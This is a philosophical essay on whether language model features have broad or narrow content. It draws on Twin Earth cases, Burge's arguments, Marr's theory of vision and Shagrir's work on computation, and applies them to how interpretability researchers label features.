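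Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, describes a similar case with two physically identical thinkers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, whose only contact with the world is through language. When they use the word "water", the first refers to H₂O and the second to XYZ, because each got the word from a community that used it for the local liquid. Chalmers does not claim that language models think, but if the models can refer to things at all, he sees no obvious reason why what they refer to could not depend on their environment in the same way.

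### Arthritis and the two hospitals

Burge's best-known example replaces the strange liquid with a difference in how people use a word. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a patient named Bert has many true beliefs about arthritis but also thinks he has it in his thigh. His doctor corrects him, because arthritis affects only the joints. Ernie is physically the same as Bert and behaves the same way, but people in his community use "arthritis" for a disease of the joints and muscles, so his doctor has nothing to correct. Burge concludes that Bert has beliefs about arthritis and Ernie does not.

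The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* divides this kind of argument into three steps. First, people can think about a kind of thing while being partly wrong about it. Second, we can imagine surroundings in which the same person's mistaken belief would be true. Third, in those surroundings the person would be thinking about a different kind of thing.

For a network version, suppose that both training corpora consist only of patients' letters. Some of the letters complain of arthritis in the thigh, and both networks learn to write "Arthritis can spread to the thigh". This sentence is false in Bert's community and true in Ernie's if the networks' words mean what the local doctors mean by them, but that is a big assumption. Bert accepts his doctor's correction because he means whatever disease his doctor means. The networks were never trained on text by a doctor, so they are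 connected to the doctors' usage only through patients who deferred to it.

In a third case, which could easily happen, a hospital trains a small language model on its staff's messages, in which "Dr Okafor" is the head of radiology. A second hospital, whose only Dr Okafor is a children's doctor, copies the model. The two networks have the same training history, so only their present surroundings could give their features different contents. Both networks' "Dr Okafor" features represent the radiologist if content depends on what a network learned from, but the copy's feature may represent the children's doctor if content depends on what a feature correlates with now.

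Philosophers have had a similar dispute about people who move from Earth to Twin Earth without noticing. Burge thinks the contents of their thoughts would change gradually, while Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens think the present environment always determines those contents. Burge's answer is hard to apply to the copied model if its weights stay fixed, because it then learns nothing from its new surroundings.

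### What the label means and what the feature represents

The feature's label doesn't settle the water case, because the label gets its meaning from how the researchers and their community use the word. Researchers on Earth labelled the feature "water", which in their English refers to H₂O. If one of them examined the network on Twin Earth, they would find the same activations on the same strings and would probably label the feature "water" again. That label would still refer to H₂O, even though the people who wrote that network's training texts had never encountered H₂O.

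Ordinary descriptions often work like this. We can call a vase pear-shaped, but it could have had that shape even if pears had never existed. Similarly, "water" might be a convenient description of a content that both networks share. A label that fits H₂O and XYZ equally well also doesn't show that the feature represents both. A cautious researcher might choose the label "clear, drinkable liquid" for a feature that in fact represents only H₂O.

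So we need an argument about the feature itself. Philosophers have defended views that suggest four verdicts on the twins' features: they represent different liquids, share a narrow content, represent only text, or have no determinate content.

### Broad content from the training texts

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand, and in the other, a student named Luke texts it. Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing about anyone. Luke's only information about Peano comes from one false sentence he read, but his word still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

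A language model's training texts have the same kind of history, which may be enough for its words to refer to things it has never encountered. On this view, the twin networks' words refer to different liquids, because people on the two planets were writing about different liquids. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model counts as part of a linguistic community, and they leave that question open.

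Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also explain the content of AI systems by their history. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives a loan applicant named Lucie a score of 550. It takes a long list of numbers as input, and its designers trained it to match the scores human assessors had given in millions of past cases. Cappelen and Dever propose that the network's outputs are about credit risk because of this causal history.

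To turn this into a twin case, suppose the same lists of numbers had recorded patients' test results, and the same scores had been doctors' estimates of the patients' health. Training would have produced the same weights, but 550 would surely have been an estimate of someone's health.

That seems right for the network's output, but the same need not be true of its internal states. In Cappelen and Dever's story, Lucie also points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its value of 13,483 means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, notes a similar gap in Koch's theory that language models can inherit the reference of names from their training texts. A chain of past uses may connect a name to its bearer, but it doesn't explain how the model's internal organisation uses that connection. In the copied hospital model,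 a name in the output and the feature behind it might refer to different people. Staff at the second hospital would take "Dr Okafor is away on Friday" to be about their own colleague, even if the feature behind the sentence still represented the radiologist.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call an internal state referentially grounded if it is about something in the world and not merely related to other representations. They argue that for this, the state must carry information about that thing, and a process such as evolution or learning must have selected the state because it carries that information.

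Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions. The training texts carry information about the world because people who live in it wrote them. Developers also often train models further on human ratings, which can favour internal states that help a model give true answers. In a later summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models that have only learned to predict text. They find the idea most plausible for formally constrained domains, such as board games. The case for broad content is therefore weaker for the 1750 networks than for a modern chatbot.

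One objection is that referring to something requires an intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) cites the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that speakers can borrow a word's reference from their community only if they intend to use the word as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can be very slight, since young children use names successfully without thinking about reference or linguistic communities. They leave open whether language models can have even a slight intention. The objection applies more strongly to words than to features, because neither of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions explicitly requires an intention.

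A more serious problem for features is that selection may not distinguish between the two liquids. Suppose human raters on both planets reward the answer "Water quenches thirst" because their local liquid quenches thirst, as both H₂O and XYZ do. One could describe the feature's function as carrying information about H₂O, or as carrying information about whatever liquid quenches thirst. On the second description, the twins' features have the same content.

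### Narrow content shared by the twins

In his paper on propositional interpretability, Chalmers holds that every mental state has narrow content and may have broad content too. The narrow content of a thought about water might be something like "the clear liquid around here". The twin networks could share this content even if their features also represented different liquids.

The best argument for narrow content is that the twin networks give the same answers to the same prompts, so an explanation of one network's answers should also work for the other's. Tim Crane similarly argues that Bert and Ernie have the same beliefs because they have the same dispositions to behave. Kent Bach adds that Bert's odd inferences about arthritis are evidence that he has a different notion from his doctor's. One might doubt that two people could have all the same dispositions, but identical weights guarantee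 this for two networks.

It is difficult to say what the shared content is. Luke's case shows that a description can pick out the wrong thing. The only information he has about Peano is that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but it was Gödel who proved this. If a model had learned about Peano from the same sentence, and its feature's content were "the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the model's false sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" would be true.

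A better description might be "the person whom my sources call Peano". But researchers would then need evidence that the network represents its sources, and finding a feature that is active on the name would not be enough.

"Around here" causes a similar problem. For Oscar, "here" is the place where he is. For a network, it could be the building that houses the computer or the places where the people who wrote its training texts lived. The building seems irrelevant to what "water" means, and using the places where those people lived again requires the network to represent them.

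Chalmers's 2024 paper suggests that a thinker without senses could still have many structural concepts, such as those of logic, mathematics and causation. The narrow content of the water feature might then be a position in a structure, roughly "the stuff that falls from clouds, fills lakes and stops thirst", with structural descriptions replacing "clouds", "lakes" and "thirst" too. This description avoids the problem of where "here" is, but it is far more complicated than the label "water".

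### Content about text

On the third verdict, both features represent facts about the word "water", such as which other words tend to appear near it. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defend a related view with a story about an octopus, retold in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025). Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually replies in place of one of the islanders. It may use the word "coconut" appropriately, but it cannot connect the word to coconuts. A model that has received only text seems to be in the same position.

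Some people reply that language models have a structural correspondence with the world, meaning that relations between their internal states mirror relations between things outside. For example, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that similarities between the activations for colour words partly mirrored similarities between the colours. Williams points out that this could be a side effect of how people write about colours. People use the names of similar colours in similar ways, so the network's states might mirror patterns in the text, which in turn mirror the colours.

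Williams argues that a correspondence can ground content only if the network exploits it. The internal relations must affect the network's processing, and the network must succeed at its task because those relations match relations outside the network. There is some evidence that the first condition can be met. Merullo and colleagues found that language models answer questions about capital cities partly by adding a vector to their activations. The same vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" could turn "China" into "Beijing", but it had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

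The second condition depends on the network's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people had not yet heard. "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer to a question about the capital, but it would still be the most probable next word. Training on text prediction rewards the probable word whether or not it is true, while training on human ratings can reward the true answer. Williams therefore sees more reason to expect representations of the world in models trained on human ratings. But even a model that only predicts text might represent the world as a step towards its predictions.

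Williams also proposes an experiment using countries that are often mentioned with a city other than their capital, such as Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. Researchers could shift a model's activations to better match either the real relations between countries and capitals or how often the words occur together. If the model relies on the real relations, the first shift should do more than the second to improve its performance on whatever its training rewarded.

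Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) did something similar when they moved the activations for cities away from the values that matched the cities' true locations. The models became worse at naming each city's country. Williams objects that the study did not test the rival explanation based on word patterns. The study also scored the models on whether their answers were true, although their training had rewarded only prediction.

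Researchers may be able to test whether a feature represents only text, but the same test would not tell them whether it represents H₂O or XYZ. Rain, lakes and thirst are related in the same ways on both planets, so a structure that matches one planet will match the other equally well. Structural correspondence can distinguish the twins' contents only when combined with something else, such as the history of their training texts.

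### No determinate content

It is also possible that nothing determines which liquid the features represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that indefinitely many networks of representations could be coherent, and coherence alone does not determine which one fits our world. They conclude that some relation to the world must determine what the representations are about. Someone who accepts this but doubts that training provides the right relation could conclude that a language model's features have no determinate content.

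Varied training texts may add to the problem. Mandelkern and Linzen note that a language model might belong to many linguistic communities at once, which could make the reference of its words indeterminate. For instance, if a network learned "Dr Okafor" from both hospitals' messages, there might be no fact about which doctor a single feature for the name represents.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people also learn words from several communities, so human reference must have some of the same indeterminacy. Few of us would conclude that people never refer to anything. It could also be indeterminate whether the water feature represents H₂O or XYZ, but clear that it does not represent giraffes. This limited indeterminacy is hard to distinguish from a shared narrow content that fits both liquids.

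Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest in their summary that a model's features may have contents that match no human concept, because its training is so unlike human learning. If so, researchers might fail to find a good label for a feature that still represents something definite.

The thought experiment alone cannot show which of the four verdicts is right, because people tend to describe the twins according to the theory of content they already accept. The case for broad content is strongest for the words of models that developers have trained to give true answers. It is weaker for features, because it is less clear what training selected them to carry information about.

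### Which labels are sensitive to the twin test?

The choice between broad and narrow content matters more for some labels than for others. It is easy to imagine twin networks whose features would represent different things for some labels, but hard to see what the difference could be for others.

| Kind of label | Example | What could differ between the twins' surroundings | Sensitive to the twin test? |
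|---|---|---|---|
| Named individual | Golden Gate Bridge | Which object has the name | Yes |
| Natural kind | Water | What the liquid is made of | Yes, if the word picks out a chemical kind |
| Kind defined by experts | Arthritis | How doctors use the word | Only if the network's content depends on their usage |
| Number | Two | Perhaps how experts use the word | Hardly |
| Syntactic category | Plural noun | Nothing relevant, if the strings and grammar are the same | No |

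Names give the clearest cases. Nobody doubts that the two Dr Okafors are different people, whereas philosophers such as Zemach doubt that "water" picked out a particular chemical in 1750. People also often share names, so researchers could meet this problem outside thought experiments. Someone who favours narrow content can still say that both networks have the same feature content, such as "a doctor named Okafor", but would have to agree that this content does not single out either doctor.

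Number concepts depend much less on surroundings. Chalmers argues in the 2024 paper that it is hard to construct a Twin Earth case for logical concepts such as *and*, metaphysical concepts such as *object*, or causal concepts such as *cause*. The same seems true of *two*, which has no hidden composition as water does. If "two" meant three on Twin Earth and the other words kept their meanings, "two plus two is four" would be false there, so careful writers would not produce the same texts. Burge's arguments suggest that someone could have even the concept *two* by deferring to other people's usage. Chalmers accepts this but thinks that someone who defers to nobody could also have the concept.

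Many real labels, such as "plural nouns", name syntactic categories. The water and arthritis cases don't affect these labels, because the strings and the grammar are the same in both communities.

A network receives numbers that stand for tokens, and a separate table records which number stands for which token, so a label for a particular string depends partly on that table. Suppose another community spoke a language with exactly the same grammar as English but a different word in place of each English one. If engineers there gave the corresponding tokens the same numbers, training would produce the same weights. The feature that is active on "the" here would be active on a different word there, although a feature for plural nouns would still be active on plural nouns. A label for a string therefore passes the twin test only if we count the table as part of the network.

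### Three ways for researchers to allow for externalism

Externalism is the view that some content is broad, meaning that it depends partly on the system's surroundings. If externalism is true, researchers cannot work out all of a system's content from its computations alone. Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with this in his paper on propositional interpretability.

One option is to include facts about the environment in the evidence for an interpretation. To decide whether a feature represents H₂O, researchers would need to know which liquid the training texts were about. Depending on which theory of content is right, they might also need to know what human raters rewarded and where people now use the model. Chalmers notes that it may be unclear in advance which environmental facts to include, and that some of them may be unknown. In 1750, for example, nobody knew what water was made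 of.

The second way is to limit interpretation to narrow content. Researchers could then ignore the history of the training texts, but they would have to write labels that fit both twins. "Water" might become "the clear liquid around here", and "Golden Gate Bridge" might become "a red suspension bridge at the entrance to a bay". They would also have to check the words in the new label, since "suspension bridge" might itself have a broad meaning. Chalmers thinks that narrow content may be enough for many interpretability purposes. However, the labels become longer, and a label that fits every possible duplicate cannot identify the bridge the training texts were about.

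The third way is a compromise in which researchers could use environmental facts where they have them and relatively narrow descriptions where they do not. Chalmers suggests that replacing "water" with "the clear liquid around here" usually loses little explanatory power. Researchers know which bridge people write about, so they could defend a broad label for the Golden Gate Bridge feature if they also had a theory on which this history fixes the feature's content. They might label a feature in the copied hospital model "a doctor named Okafor" until they found out where the model came from. They would also need to record which kind of label they were using, because a reader who sees only "water" cannot tell whether it is a claim about H₂O or a short name for a content that both twins share.

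## A precedent from vision science: is Marr's theory individualist?

People's verdicts on cases like Twin Earth tend to follow the theory of content they already accept. In 1986, Burge instead looked for evidence in how a working science classifies the states it studies. Francescotti (1991), in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, describes this as leaving the armchair to see what psychologists actually do.

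Burge chose the theory of human vision that the neuroscientist David Marr developed at MIT in the 1970s. Like interpretability researchers, Marr studied processing inside a system and named some of its internal states after things outside it, such as surfaces. If Marr's theory is individualist despite those names, then a label like "Golden Gate Bridge" does not by itself make an interpretability study anti-individualist. If it is anti-individualist, we need to know why, and whether the same reason applies to interpretability.

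### How Marr explained vision

In *Representing Visual Information*, Marr (1977) treats vision as the construction of symbolic descriptions from images. It starts with the light intensity at each point of a two-dimensional image. The visual system first builds a "primal sketch" of the intensity changes, then a sketch of the depth and orientation of surfaces as seen from the viewer's position, and finally a description of each object's three-dimensional shape.

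Marr explained such processes at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes, which is addition, and why addition is right for a shop. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether the customer pays for them in two piles, and buying something and then returning it should cost nothing. Addition meets these requirements. The algorithmic level covers the steps, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying, and the hardware level covers the parts that perform them.

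To find edges, the retina computes, on Marr's account,

$$\nabla^2 G * I(x, y)$$

where $I(x,y)$ is the light intensity at each point, $G$ blurs the image and $\nabla^2$ measures how the slope of the intensity is changing. Suppose the intensities along a line are 10, 10, 12, 18, 20 and 20. The steps between them are 0, 2, 6, 2 and 0, and the differences between those steps are 2, 4, −4 and −2. The sign changes where the intensity rises from 12 to 18, which is the steepest part of the line. Marr called such a place a zero-crossing.

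A zero-crossing is only a fact about the image. The visual system detects things in the world by applying filters with different amounts of blur and locating where their zero-crossings coincide. This works because shadows, creases and the boundaries of objects each have a definite location, rather than being spread out like waves. When zero-crossings from several filters coincide, a single thing in the world probably caused them.

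Depth perception relies on another assumption. A nearby object appears at slightly different positions in the two eyes' images, and the difference, called disparity, indicates how far away it is. But the visual system has to work out which points in the two images belong together, and even four identical dots in each image can be paired in 24 ways. Shagrir explains in *Content, Computation and Externalism* that Marr's theory assumes disparity changes smoothly across most of the image, because matter forms objects whose surfaces vary little compared with their distance from the viewer. Marr argued that if this and two other constraints hold, and the image has enough detail, only one match is possible and it is correct.

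Shimon Ullman proved a similar result for moving objects. If an object is rigid, three views of four of its points, not all in one plane, are enough to determine its three-dimensional structure. Egan notes that Marr's theory only requires the visual system to work in a way that succeeds when such assumptions are true, not to represent them explicitly.

### Burge's argument

Egan sets out Burge's argument in seven steps, which in simpler terms are:

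1. Marr's theory describes visual states as representing things.
2. It identifies its basic representations, and the information they carry, by the physical things that normally cause them and to which they normally apply.
3. So if different things had regularly caused these states, their content would have been different.
4. We can conceive of a world where different physical conditions, and perhaps different optical laws, regularly cause exactly the same events in a person's eyes and nervous system.
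5. In that world, the person's visual states would have different content even though the person's internal physical history was the same.
6. The theory classifies some visual states by their content.
7. So individualism is false of the theory.

Suppose thin shadows normally cause a certain state in Anna's visual system. Anna's duplicate lives where there are no thin shadows, but fine cracks in surfaces produce the same pattern on the retina and so the same state. If the state meant "shadow" in both of them, the duplicate would be wrong nearly every time, despite getting around well. Morton (1993), in *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory*, emphasises this part of the argument. Marr wanted to explain why vision succeeds, so the theory assigns contents that are true under normal conditions, and those conditions differ for Anna and her duplicate.

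Morton finds concrete cases hard to imagine and thinks Burge does not provide convincing ones. The cracks would have to imitate shadows from every angle, and every later stage of vision would need a consistent new interpretation. Step 4 is much easier for a language model. Twin networks only need matching strings, and the model that one hospital copies from another gets new surroundings without any change in the laws of optics.

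Step 2 is harder to apply to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. If "normally" means "most often", the bridge may not be the feature's normal cause, since so much of its weaker activity is on texts that aren't about the bridge. An anti-individualist could say that only strong activations count, or only those that helped the model during training. Either answer might be right, but justifying it would take a theory of what the feature is for. Marr had such a theory for vision, but Anthropic's study does not give one for this feature. Burge's argument therefore does not yet show that the feature has broad content.

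### One content for both cases

Egan reports a reply from Gabriel Segal, who rejects step 2. On Segal's reading, Marr's theory assigns a more general content that Anna and the duplicate share. In the example, the shared content might be "thin dark mark", which is true of both shadows and cracks. Neither person is then regularly mistaken, and we can explain their success without giving their states different contents. The theory would still be about representation, as step 1 requires, but the content would be narrow.

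Egan objects that a content general enough to cover every possible normal cause would have to be a list of very different alternatives, such as "a shadow, or a crack, or whatever else might produce the same state in some other world". It is also hard to see what such a list could explain that a plain property of the image could not. Marr warned against reading too much into the names used at the earliest stages of visual processing. The primal sketch contains items called "edges" and "bars", but individually they do not reliably correspond to things like object boundaries.

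Segal's reply works fairly well for neuron 9, the "plant" neuron in Ramaswamy and colleagues' scene-recognition network. If an identical network had learned from photographs that matched the originals pixel for pixel but showed plastic plants, the general content "something that looks like a plant" would fit the neuron in both networks. This content is short and isn't a list of possible causes. It is also more useful than a description of the image if the neuron responds to ferns, cacti and palms that share no simple pattern of pixels.

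Segal also holds that what a stage of processing represents is tightly constrained by what the next stage uses. Researchers can test what later layers of a network use. If they use neuron 9 only to tell a greenhouse from a garage, nothing they do depends on whether the plants are alive. Egan's objection is more convincing for the Llama 3.1 feature that is active on the letters "coff". "Contains the letters 'coff'" describes what activates the feature, and a more general content about drinks and funerals would add nothing.

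### Using the world to describe a state

Francescotti says Marr's theory refers to the environment in three ways. Its goal is to explain how people see external things, it uses physical assumptions to explain why vision is reliable, and it draws on facts about what people can see to identify what a state represents. Francescotti denies that any of these makes the theory anti-individualist. As with the scale on the Oslo thermometer, scientists may need a fact about the environment to describe a state, without that fact being part of what makes it the state it is.

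Francescotti imagines a psychologist who identifies mental states with brain states. That theory is individualist by definition, but the psychologist would still have to explain why vision works in daylight but fails in total darkness or when electrodes stimulate the visual cortex. To do so, the psychologist would need to list the same sort of environmental conditions as Marr did.

According to Shagrir, Keith Butler made a related argument. Vision scientists classify visual content by external objects, but this practice alone does not show that the content essentially depends on those objects, as Burge needed it to. In *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (1992), Egan holds that Marr's theory proper consists of mathematically specified processes that would be the same in any environment. She treats broad content as part of an explanatory model that scientists add to show how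 those processes enable people to see.

Francescotti's distinction applies to neuron 239 in the scene-recognition network. Ramaswamy and colleagues treated it as the same neuron even though its label changed from "pool table" to "horse". They described the neuron using photographs of external things but identified it by its place in the network. This is a problem for step 6 of Burge's argument, because researchers can identify a neuron or a feature without first determining its content. Burge could reply that explanations group states by their labels, however researchers tell them apart. That may be true of some explanations, but the existence of labels does not establish it.

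### Parts of larger systems, and the tasks they perform

Martin Davies defended Burge's conclusion with a different example, which Shagrir discusses. In this example, a component of the visual system, the "visex", computes depth from disparity, and a physically identical component in some remote creature's auditory system, the "audex", computes a property of sounds. Davies argues that a theory of the visex generalises over parts of visual systems, while a theory of the audex generalises over parts of auditory systems, so the two components' states belong to different computational types. This would be so even though someone could swap the components without changing how either creature worked.

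The rest of the creature differs in this example, so an individualist can accept that the contents differ. Perhaps the other parts of the visual system give the visex its content. A feature is also a small part of a larger system. Physically identical parts of two networks could represent different things because the surrounding layers differ, and that would not make either network's content broad.

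Davies's argument is weak when we apply it to the internal states of the Othello network that record a white disc on a square. Researchers who study how networks keep track of a game would surely group this network with its duplicate trained on games with coins, because the rules and the structure of the board are the same. The argument is stronger for a network that scores loan applicants and a duplicate that assesses patients. Bankers and doctors would put those two in different groups, although someone studying only their internal processing might not.

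Lawrence Shapiro's *A Clearer Vision* (1997) shifts attention from the component to its task. It argues that the computational level is essential to explaining visual processes, and that explanations at this level are about representation and are not individualist. In Shapiro's view, Egan mistakenly equated the goals of the whole theory with those of its algorithmic level. The cash register example helps explain the argument's appeal, because a list of the machine's internal steps would leave out why a shop uses it.

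For the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", the argument depends on the model's task, as Williams's did. An explanation of the model's success has to mention actual capitals only if the task is to name them correctly. Marr could assume that vision is for finding out about nearby objects, but we can't assume that a model trained only to predict text is for finding out about the world. Shapiro's argument is therefore stronger for models also trained to give true answers. Even then, it supports a claim about how to explain their success, not about every internal state.

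### One state, one content

Morton accepts a limited version of Burge's conclusion and adds a restriction. In standard theories of computation, a mechanism computes a function $F$ if

$$I(P(c)) = F(I(c))$$

Here $c$ is a physical state, $P(c)$ is the state that follows it, and $I$ is an interpretation, which maps each state to what it stands for. If a state that holds 4 and 5 leads to one that holds 9, the equation is true whether the numbers stand for cars or for goals. The equation alone is a very weak condition, because without limits on $I$ and $P$, every physical system would compute every function.

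Morton thinks scientists can have good reasons to interpret identical systems differently when their environments differ, and to that extent Burge is right. But within a single theory, the same physical state must always have the same content. Otherwise scientists could make any perception count as a success by changing what the state represents whenever it would have been wrong. If Anna's state meant "shadow" when there was a shadow and "crack" when there was a crack, we could say her vision never failed, but we would not have explained why it succeeded.

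Within one theory of BERT, Morton's rule forbids a researcher from labelling neuron 221 "songs" for the Quora questions and "dates" for Wikipedia, which would let them count both sets of activations as correct. The researcher could say that the neuron's meaning depends on other neurons, but would then have to identify those neurons and check that they differ between the two cases.

Morton allows a second theory for a different environment because a system succeeds in its surroundings by exploiting regularities there. Even if the two datasets count as different environments, this reason does not justify two theories of BERT. The network was the same for both datasets and had not adapted to each separately, and two sets of labels are not evidence that it exploited regularities in each. The rule is useful whether or not content is broad. For twin networks, it requires each network's labels to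 be consistent, but it does not tell researchers whether the two networks should have the same labels.

### Which computation is the system performing?

Burge and Egan disagree about whether content is part of the computation, but both assume that the formal process inside the visual system stays the same when the environment changes. Shagrir questions this assumption because one physical system can carry out several formal processes at once, and something has to determine which of them is the computation the theory describes.

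Shagrir's example is an electronic gate whose inputs and outputs can be low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) or high (above 5 volts):

| Inputs | Output | If only "high" counts as 1 | If "middle" and "high" count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

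This is an AND gate if the dividing line is at 5 volts, because it then gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the line is at 2.5 volts, it is an OR gate, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Both descriptions are true, and measuring the gate's voltages can't rule either out. Shagrir argues that the task determines which description applies, and that a task such as adding numbers or finding depth involves what the states represent. If a neuron's activity is below a certain level for green objects and above it for red ones, the theory should put the dividing line at that level.

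The computation depends on how the represented things fall into groups, not on which particular things they are. If the same two levels corresponded to round and rectangular objects instead, the computation would be the same. Shagrir also leaves open whether content is broad, that is, whether it depends on the environment. Unless we already accept that it does, the argument doesn't establish that computation depends on the environment.

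The argument helps explain why the threshold matters so much for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A researcher could treat the feature as a test for the bridge if the threshold is high, or for landmarks in general if it is low. A theory of the model's task could give a reason to prefer one of these interpretations, but it could not distinguish our bridge from a duplicate in another world, because the texts would fall into the same groups in both worlds.

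Outside facts could make a difference if they changed how activations are grouped. Suppose the hospital model's "Dr Okafor" feature activates at about 6 on messages about scans and about 3 on messages about children. At a hospital where one Dr Okafor does both jobs, the useful line is between inactive and active. At another, where two doctors share the name, a line between 3 and 6 would separate them. On Shagrir's view, the same network might then be performing different computations at the two hospitals. An individualist could reply that the real computation uses the full range of numbers and that both lines are merely convenient. Shagrir answers that cognitive scientists classify systems by the structure relevant to a task, not by everything the hardware does. The question is still open, and in a more recent discussion, *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir complains that Egan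 has yet to give her view of such cases.

### Physical assumptions and training statistics

Marr's physical assumptions and the statistics of a training set both concern regularities that a system relies on implicitly. But Marr's theory involves regularities in images and the physical facts that explain them, while training statistics correspond only to the regularities in images.

| | Depth perception | Golden Gate Bridge feature |
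|---|---|---|
| Input | Light intensities in two images | Mostly tokens |
| Regularity in the input | Disparity changes smoothly across most of the image | "Toll" often appears near "Golden Gate" |
| Fact behind the regularity | Matter forms objects with smooth surfaces | The bridge charges a toll, and people write about it |

Twin networks have the same inputs and statistics, and only the facts in the last row can differ between them. Showing that a feature depends on a particular training statistic therefore would not establish that its content is broad. Burge's argument has the same structure, because the duplicate's eyes receive the same patterns of light as Anna's and only the causes of those patterns differ.

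Training statistics can still explain mistakes. Suppose a model learned from texts like those in corpus A, where the only red suspension bridge was the Golden Gate. Its feature would also be active when it read about the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, and researchers can find out what it would write next. If it went on to write about San Francisco, we could explain the error by saying that it relied on a regularity that no longer held, much as Marr could explain an optical illusion. If it wrote sensibly about Lisbon, there would be no error to explain, and "red suspension bridge" would be the better label.

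Marr's assumptions are also far more general. The smoothness of surfaces affects nearly everything people see, and in a few cases it can be proved that an assumption is enough to recover the right answer. Nobody has proved a similar theorem about the word "toll". *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (Shagrir, 2010) argues that the "why" part of Marr's computational level explains why a function suits its task by showing that relations between cells resemble mathematical relations in the outside world. For a language model, the corresponding explanation might cite relations between things in the world or relations between words, and a training statistic is consistent with both.

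Interpretability researchers have an advantage over Marr, who could not examine the scenes that shaped human vision over millions of years. When developers release a model's training data, researchers can search it for the texts that activate a feature and trace some of them to their authors. They can also change the data and train the model again, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello transcripts. Researchers could then settle Burge's claims about normal causes partly by counting, though they would still need a theory of content to decide which causes to count.

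Choosing what a feature represents is harder for text than for vision. Light travels from an object to the eye according to physical laws, but a sentence about a bridge comes from a writer, who may be mistaken, lying or writing fiction. The normal cause of a feature's activity could be the bridge, people's beliefs about the bridge, or a string of letters. Vision scientists also have to choose between an object and its image, but they can argue for the object because people use vision to avoid walking into things. A model that only predicts text can succeed without interacting with the bridge.

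Researchers also tend to work in the opposite order from Marr. He started with the computational theory because he thought that anyone who got it wrong would almost certainly get the algorithm wrong too, and he compared studying neurons alone to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. With sparse autoencoders, researchers usually find a direction first, label it from activating examples, and only later ask what the model uses it for. The Othello study is closer to Marr's method because the researchers knew from the start that choosing a legal move requires knowing the position. Burge's argument begins with an explanation of how a system succeeds at a task, and researchers don't yet have one for most labelled features.

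## What published explanations use their labels for

A label like "Texas" can remind readers which part of the network is which, help researchers predict the result of the next experiment, or connect the model's answer to a fact about Texas. We can find out which of these uses a published explanation depends on by removing the label and checking what the explanation loses.

To test an explanation, we first replace each label with a bare index, such as "group 2". If the explanation works as well as before, the labels were only for the reader's convenience. We then replace the original labels with ones that fit a twin network whose training texts were about a different place with the same name. If the explanation still works, it does not depend on broad content, although it may depend on narrow content that the twins share. If it fails, it may depend on broad content, or only on a separate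 fact about the surroundings, which researchers could state without attributing broad content to any feature.

### What researchers want to explain

Whether a missing label matters depends on what the explanation is for. Anthropic says its interpretability work aims to understand how models think and why they behave as they do, which should make unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms, by working out what the parts do and how they work together. One of their examples is CLIP, an image model that could mistake an apple for a phone if the apple had a note reading "phone" stuck to it. Researchers could explain the mistake after finding neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

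Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, formally define the field. Under their definition, its explanations must be about the network itself rather than a larger product built around it, cite real entities rather than useful fictions, trace a continuous chain of causes, and be falsifiable. They contrast such explanations with those that appeal to a purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. The definition does not mention the network's surroundings, but they say that activations are a representation only if they correspond to features of the input "and hence the external world". This inference is missing a step, because a string of tokens corresponds to a particular bridge only if its writer meant that bridge.

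Williams and colleagues describe a feature, as a first approximation, as a correspondence between something inside the model and an external condition that the model uses in a task. For a Golden Gate Bridge feature, that condition could be the bridge or the words "Golden Gate", since both are outside the network. They also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, and think the best division depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand how the model generalises or detect deception.

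Some researchers have more practical aims. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a team that now prefers work it can test on measurable tasks related to current safety problems. For that purpose, a label only has to be useful. We can't tell from these descriptions whether labels attribute broad content, so we have to look at the explanations themselves.

### From Dallas to Austin

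*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The aim was to learn whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised the completion from a similar sentence.

The researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then drew a graph of which features affected which others on a single prompt, and grouped features with related meanings under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested it by intervening on the real model. They fixed the labels and groups before running these tests.

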